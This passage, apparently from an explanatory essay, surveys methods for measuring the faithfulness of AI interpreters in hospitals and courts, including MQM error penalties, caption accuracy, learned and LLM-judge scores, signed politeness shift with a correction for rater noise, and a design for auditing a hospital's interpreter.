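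In cases brought by the government, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978 requires federal judges to use a certified human interpreter, or another qualified one if none is reasonably available. In California, 35 legal and community groups have called for a halt to AI-generated court translations without qualified human review (Chang, 2026, *Automated Translation Errors in California Courts Raise Concerns Over Korean Americans’ Access*). Live testimony leaves no time for that review, so a court that allowed an AI interpreter would need a rule about how faithful the interpretation must be and a recording of the witness's own words.

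## Measuring faithfulness

A hospital can require its AI interpreter to say "bastard" when a patient says *cabrón*, but the rule is of little use if the hospital can't tell how often the interpreter breaks it. A bilingual colleague can check one conversation by listening to it, but the hospital needs measurements to compare two products or find out whether an update has made one worse. Most existing measures come from written translation, and they detect wrong dates much better than missing insults.

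### Counting errors

The most direct method is for people who know both languages to mark every error and judge how serious it is. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the usual framework for this, sorts errors by type, such as omission or wrong terminology, and by severity. In a common version, a major error counts five times as much as a minor one:

penalty = 5 × (major errors) + (minor errors)

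Evaluators often divide the result by the number of words, so that they can compare texts of different lengths.

The choice of five has some support. In a 2021 study of machine translation, Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and found that 5 gave the most stable rankings. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, asked ten working interpreters how many minor errors do as much damage as one major error, and the most common answer was five.

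A single total can still be misleading. A rendering that loses the word "not" and has four trivial slips gets the same penalty, nine, as one with nine trivial slips. The second is much safer for the doctor to rely on, so a hospital should ask for the number of major errors as well as the total.

Softening is easy to undercount. Five softened remarks marked as minor errors weigh as much as one major error, even though together they may hide the patient's whole complaint. Evaluators who work from transcripts can't mark a lost tone of voice, and the penalty doesn't account for delay.

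### Caption accuracy

For live captions, many broadcasters and regulators use the NER model, developed by Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100%

N is the number of words and punctuation marks in the captions. E stands for edition errors, where the captioner left out or changed something, and R for recognition errors, where the software recognized the speech incorrectly. A minor error counts as 0.25, a standard one as 0.5, and a serious one, which gives the viewer false but plausible information, as 1. Edits that lose no information are not penalized.

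Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. A missing "um" therefore raises the score as much as a missing "not".

The usual pass mark under the NER model is 98%, which is too low for a clinic. Captions for three to four minutes of talk, about 500 words, could contain ten serious errors and still pass. The percentage also leaves out delay, tone and whether the captions show who is speaking, so evaluators have to report those separately.

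### Learned scores

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on programs trained to predict the ratings that people would give. The best known belong to the COMET family. A version that needs no reference translation turns the source and the translation into two long lists of numbers, *s* and *h*, which roughly represent their meanings. It then joins four lists together:

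e = (*h*, *s*, |*h* − *s*|, *h* ⊙ *s*)

At each position, the third list contains the difference between *h* and *s*, and the fourth contains their product. A small neural network, trained on translations that people had rated, converts *e* into one score. The hospital can't tell from the score whether a sentence lost a date or an insult.

Learned scores agree only moderately with people. *Omnilingual MT* compared several of them with human ratings in 77 language directions. Its own new score had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, and older scores had between 0.43 and 0.47. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The scores often failed to penalize translations in the wrong language. It helped to multiply each score by a language detector's confidence that the translation was in the right language.

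Live speech adds a further problem because text-based scores need a transcript of the source, which in a live system usually comes from a speech recogniser. When Züfle and colleagues replaced human transcripts with automatic ones, a leading score's agreement with human ratings of English–German translations fell from 0.33 to 0.28.

Züfle and colleagues also tested scores on almost 16,000 pairs of translations in which only the speaker's delivery, such as stress, intonation or emotion, showed which one was right. Text-based scores were right exactly half the time, which is inevitable without access to the recording. Of two programs that did receive the recording, one was right about 51% of the time and the other between 20% and 38%, though the test counted ties as failures, which may explain some of the results below 50%. The researchers found that the programs tended to ignore the source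 audio, that some discarded the relevant features of the voice, and that their training data contained very few examples where delivery mattered.

Learned scores can also penalise good interpreting. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a speaker who repeats a warning. Professional interpreters preferred a translation that condensed the repetition, but two versions of COMET scored a wordier one higher. The researchers, most of whom work at Huawei, had interpreters rate six commercial systems translating from English into Chinese. COMET ranked only 9 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the interpreters did, little better than chance.

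### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge translations according to written instructions, so an auditor can tell it to accept condensation but not lost facts. In EviSI, a model first lists the key facts and statements in the source. It then checks each translation against the list, and an ordinary program computes the score:

S = max(0, 100 − D_A − D_E − D_L − D_F)

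The four deductions are for facts such as names and quantities (A), statements and conditions (E), logic (L) and fluency (F). The deduction for each fact is 4 × importance × loss, where importance runs from 1 to 3. Loss is 0 for a faithful paraphrase, 0.5 for a partly correct version, 0.8 for a missing fact and 1 for a contradiction. If a dose has an importance of 3, the deduction is therefore 9.6 points for leaving it out and 12 for getting it wrong.

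EviSI ranked the six English–Chinese systems in the same order as the interpreters did. From Chinese into English, it agreed with them on 11 of the 15 comparisons. It was much less reliable for individual renderings, where its correlation with the interpreters' scores was about 0.43 in both directions, not clearly better than that of a COMET-type score.

Ranking translation systems is easier than judging a single translated sentence because errors in the scores partly cancel out over hundreds of examples. The IWSLT conference tests scoring programs on each task separately in its *Speech Translation Metrics track*. A hospital might reasonably use such a program to choose between products, but not to decide whether a patient's complaint was conveyed accurately to her doctor.

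EviSI works from text, so it can't assess tone. Some judges use the audio. *STEB* (2026) has a model rate translation quality and emotional consistency separately from 1 to 5, and explain any score below 5. Separate ratings are sensible because a single rating would make a perfect translation in a flat voice look almost perfect. But audio judges need testing too. When Züfle and colleagues gave a small 2025 speech model only the recording and a translation, it scored the correct translation higher in just 28% to 33% of the pairs that depended on delivery, with ties again counted as failures.

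### Questions about the source

In another method, the auditor writes questions about the source, and a person or model tries to answer them using only the rendering. The score is the fraction of questions answered correctly.

Suppose the source is the patient's statement that she stopped "those damn pills" two weeks ago because they made her faint, and that the doctor's colleague ignored her when she told him. The auditor could ask:

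1. When did she stop taking the pills?
2. Why did she stop?
3. Did the pills give her a rash?
4. Is she complaining about the colleague?

The right answer to the third question is "She doesn't say," so it tests whether the rendering invented something. If the rendering ends "and I'm not sure your colleague had time to listen," the listener will probably get the first three right and the fourth wrong, for a score of 75%. Without the fourth question, the same rendering would score 100%. The method finds only errors the auditor asks about, so the list must include questions about anger, certainty and threats.

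People can also guess the right answer. Most would say that a patient stopped taking her pills because of side effects, even if the rendering gave no reason. To allow for this, the auditor should have a second group answer the questions without the rendering. In a test of live interpreting, the first group should hear the rendering only once and at its original speed, as a doctor would.

### Measuring the direction of change

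A system that softens speech makes errors that mostly go in one direction. To detect this, bilingual raters can place each source utterance and its rendering on an ordered scale, such as the one that Ferrara and colleagues used, which runs from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo). If sᵢ is the level of source utterance *i*, rᵢ is the level of its rendering and there are *n* utterances, then:

signed shift = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

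mean absolute change = (1/n) × Σ |rᵢ − sᵢ|

Suppose an auditor tests two systems on 100 utterances each.

| System | Up one level | Down one level | Unchanged | Mean absolute change | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Both systems have the same mean absolute change, but the signed shift shows that system B makes speakers sound politer whenever it changes their politeness level. A hospital needs both figures because it should also worry about system A's erratic changes.

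A signed shift of zero can also hide softening. If system A made ten polite remarks ruder and ten insults milder, the changes would cancel out. Ferrara and colleagues avoided this by calculating the shift separately for sentences that started at each level.

### Noise that looks like softening

Splitting the results by level can make rating mistakes look like softening, because a mistake can only move a sentence down from the top of the scale.

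Suppose 100 sentences are truly at level 3 and 100 are truly at level 4, and raters are wrong by one level 10% of the time in each possible direction. They will put 100 sentences at level 4, of which 90 belong there and ten are really at level 3. A perfect system then translates these 100 sentences without changing their level, and other raters with the same error rates rate the renderings. Of the 90 that belong at level 4, nine will get a 3. Of the ten that don't, eight will get a 3, one will get a 2 and one will get a 4. The ratings fall by a total of 9 + 8 + 2 = 19 levels, so the perfect system has a signed shift of −0.19, which is almost as bad as system B's.

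The remedy is to have different people rate the originals a second time, without seeing the first ratings. The auditor uses the first rating only to sort the sentences into groups, and subtracts the second rating, sᵢ′, from the rating of the rendering:

corrected shift = mean of (rᵢ − sᵢ′) for sentences first rated at level *c*

In the example, the second ratings of the originals would also average 3.81 instead of 4, so the corrected shift would be zero. If a real system showed an uncorrected shift of −0.40, about half of it would be noise. Ferrara and colleagues collected two independent ratings of every sentence, so their data would allow this correction.

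Software could rate far more sentences than people can, but it did so poorly in their study. They scored 12 automatic classifiers against their experts' ratings using F1, which falls with false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The best classifier, a conventional program trained on some of the experts' ratings, scored 0.53 overall. The best of the six language models scored 0.47.

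The classifiers also disagreed about the amount of softening. For sentences that it labelled taboo, Qwen 2.5 14B found an average fall of only 0.6 levels, while Llama 3.1 8B found a fall of 2.3 and the experts found 1.7. An auditor who relied on Qwen would have missed most of the softening. Newer and larger models may do better, but a model trained to prefer polite language might not flag a polite translation of an insult, so a hospital should compare any model with human raters before trusting it.

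### Added and removed toxicity

To measure added toxicity, *Omnilingual MT* uses a classifier that gives each sentence a raw score, *z*, which is higher for more toxic sentences. Because the classifier may rate one language as more toxic than another on average, the researchers subtract μ, its mean score for harmless sentences in the same language. Added toxicity is the difference between the adjusted scores:

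Δ = (z_rendering − μ_target) − (z_source − μ_source)

The method flags a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and the classifier gives the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic. The threshold is set so that only about 5% of harmless test pairs would exceed it.

A test for softening can use the mirror image:

removed toxicity = (z_source − μ_source) − (z_rendering − μ_target)

The auditor would flag a rendering if this figure exceeded a threshold and the *source* had more than a 20% probability of being toxic. The threshold has to come from real insults and threats that professional translators have rendered faithfully, because harmless sentences have no toxicity to lose.

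As an invented example, suppose harmless sentences average −4 in Spanish and −5 in English. *Su colega es un cabrón* gets a raw score of 2, which is 6 above the Spanish average. The translation "Your colleague is a bastard" gets 1, which is also 6 above the English average, so the removed toxicity is 0. The translation "Your colleague wasn't very kind" gets −3, which is only 2 above, so the removed toxicity is 4.

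The result depends heavily on the classifier. If the classifier doesn't recognise a regional insult, it will give the source a low score, and the auditor will never learn that the insult was lost. Given one toxic and one harmless sentence, the *Omnilingual MT* classifier scores the toxic one higher about 86% of the time, averaged over 30 languages. That is useful for finding patterns, but the classifier still makes many mistakes on individual sentences.

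Comparing the output with a human version of the same sentence would help. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) study programs designed to remove abuse from text. They propose comparing each result with both the abusive original and a clean version written by a person, because a single classifier score depends too much on how the classifier was calibrated. An auditor of an interpreter could compare the rendering with a human translation that keeps the insult. Neither method would catch the softening of a threat that contains no toxic language, such as "I know where your children go to school."

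### Good scores and bad conversations

Fantinuoli argues that speech translation suffers from an "accuracy illusion", in which systems do well on tests of isolated sentences but fail in conversation. In his example of a business meeting, the system runs two turns behind and can't tell what "this proposal" refers to. The participants interrupt each other, go back over old points and finally give up and speak English.

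The meeting is hypothetical, and Fantinuoli relies on other researchers' studies instead of new data. Sperber and colleagues cite two of the same 2024 studies. One found that machine translation beat human interpreters on standard text scores, and the other reported parity. Yet users seemed to have a better experience with human interpreters. Sperber and colleagues infer that the difference comes largely from things the tests leave out, such as awareness of the situation and recovery from errors.

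Another explanation is that the tests used speech that was too easy. Ding compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters (14 professionals and 12 advanced students), all working from English into Chinese. The material was a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table shows the best system's result on each extract, counting five minor errors as one major error.

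| Extract | Errors by the best system | Human interpreters it beat |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech, first part** | 7.0 | 22 of 26 |
| **Speech, second part** | 7.0 | 21 of 26 |
| **Interview, first part** | 14.4 | 3 of 26 |
| **Interview, second part** | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

In the interview, one speaker said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all." The system that had done best on the speech merged the two remarks into one that thanked someone for not making the speaker attend in person. When Amodei said that the "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five systems interpreted "march" as the month. No human interpreter made either mistake.

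The best system and the best interpreters also made different kinds of errors, so similar error totals can carry different risks. In the second part of the speech, the system made no minor omissions but four major errors of meaning or logic, while the eight best interpreters averaged about six minor omissions and one such major error. Ding points out that an omission leaves listeners with less information, whereas a distortion can give them wrong information without any sign that it is wrong.

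Ding tested the systems in February 2026, so current products may do better. The study used only one speaker of each kind, and the interview was faster, at about 170 words a minute against 140, so the gap can't be attributed to spontaneity alone. The raters judged the systems' text, not their voices. Still, the study suggests that the accuracy illusion is partly about accuracy itself. A hospital that tests its interpreter on prepared speeches will overestimate how well it translates patients.

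Tests of tone also show a gap between machine and human translation. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) asked teams to translate utterances from English and Spanish conversations while preserving the speaker's intent, such as encouraging a friend to continue a story. Even the best system scored 1.2 points below human translation on a five-point scale. According to Interspeech's challenge page, most of the clips last one to four seconds, so the test covers tone within a remark but not the flow of a conversation.

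Automatic measures of tone can't yet replace such panels. *PACT* (2026), which describes a method for more expressive speech translation, reports a correlation of 0.41 between its main automatic measure and people's ratings, so the measure accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the ratings. Human tests can be weak too. For *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026), five raters judged 15 samples in each translation direction, and all five were authors or members of their laboratory. They gave their own system the highest marks for accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that the scores may be biased.

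Fantinuoli wants evaluators to measure whether people achieve their goals in a conversation, which he admits is expensive and hard to standardise. This would reveal delays and confusion that sentence scores can't capture. But a conversation can go smoothly even when the interpreting is unfaithful. If an interpreter softens a patient's complaint, the appointment may end sooner and more pleasantly, and the doctor may report that it went well. To check faithfulness, evaluators would have to ask the patient what she wanted the doctor to understand, then ask the doctor what he understood.

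### An audit of a hospital's interpreter

A hospital could combine these measures in an audit. The audit would start with native speakers performing pairs of scripts that differ in only one respect.

| What differs | First version | Second version | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voice** | "Nobody told me," said calmly | The same words, shouted | Whether the doctor can tell them apart |
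| **Wording** | "Your colleague wasn't very kind." | "Your colleague is a bastard." | The corrected signed shift |
| **Stakes** | "I think I took my vitamin this morning." | "I think I took my warfarin this morning." | Whether "I think" survives in both |

Matched scripts make the cause of a difference easier to identify. If the system translates the calm version fully and drops half of the shouted one, the words can't be the reason. The auditor should run each script several times, because the same model can translate it differently from one run to the next. The auditor should also use the hospital's actual settings, because a test of the developer's standard version would miss an instruction to make patients sound courteous.

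Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If a system softens one threat in 100, a test with 100 threats has a 37% chance of finding no failures. With 300 threats, the chance falls to about 5%.

Several professional interpreters should work from the same recordings to show what is achievable, since even professionals vary widely. Bilingual raters then judge all the renderings without knowing which system or person produced them. This is difficult if they can hear a synthetic voice, so they should judge the words from transcripts, with human and machine versions mixed together as in Ding's study. They should judge tone from the audio in a separate round. The raters may still recognise some machine output by its mistakes.

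The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. It might require that the system make no more major errors than the professionals did, that its corrected signed shift be close to theirs at every level, and that it lose no threats. A single average would not be enough, because good scores for small talk could offset a serious error such as a missing "not".

Scripts can't cover everything patients say, so the hospital also needs spot checks of real appointments. It should choose these at random rather than rely on complaints, because patients who don't know the system changed their words have no reason to complain. It should also repeat the scripted test whenever the developer updates the model.

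Spot checks require recordings of the patient's voice, which may reveal her illness, her family's affairs and what she thinks of her doctor. The hospital must ask her permission, and this skews the sample. Patients who are furious with the hospital may be the least willing to let it keep a recording, and a softening system would change their speech the most.

Deleting the audio after two raters have scored it would limit the intrusion on patients' privacy, but then nobody could recheck a disputed score. Actors with invented medical histories could replace some of the patients, and their recordings would not reveal anyone's private information. The actors should improvise around a few fixed lines, since fully scripted speech would make the system look better than it is.
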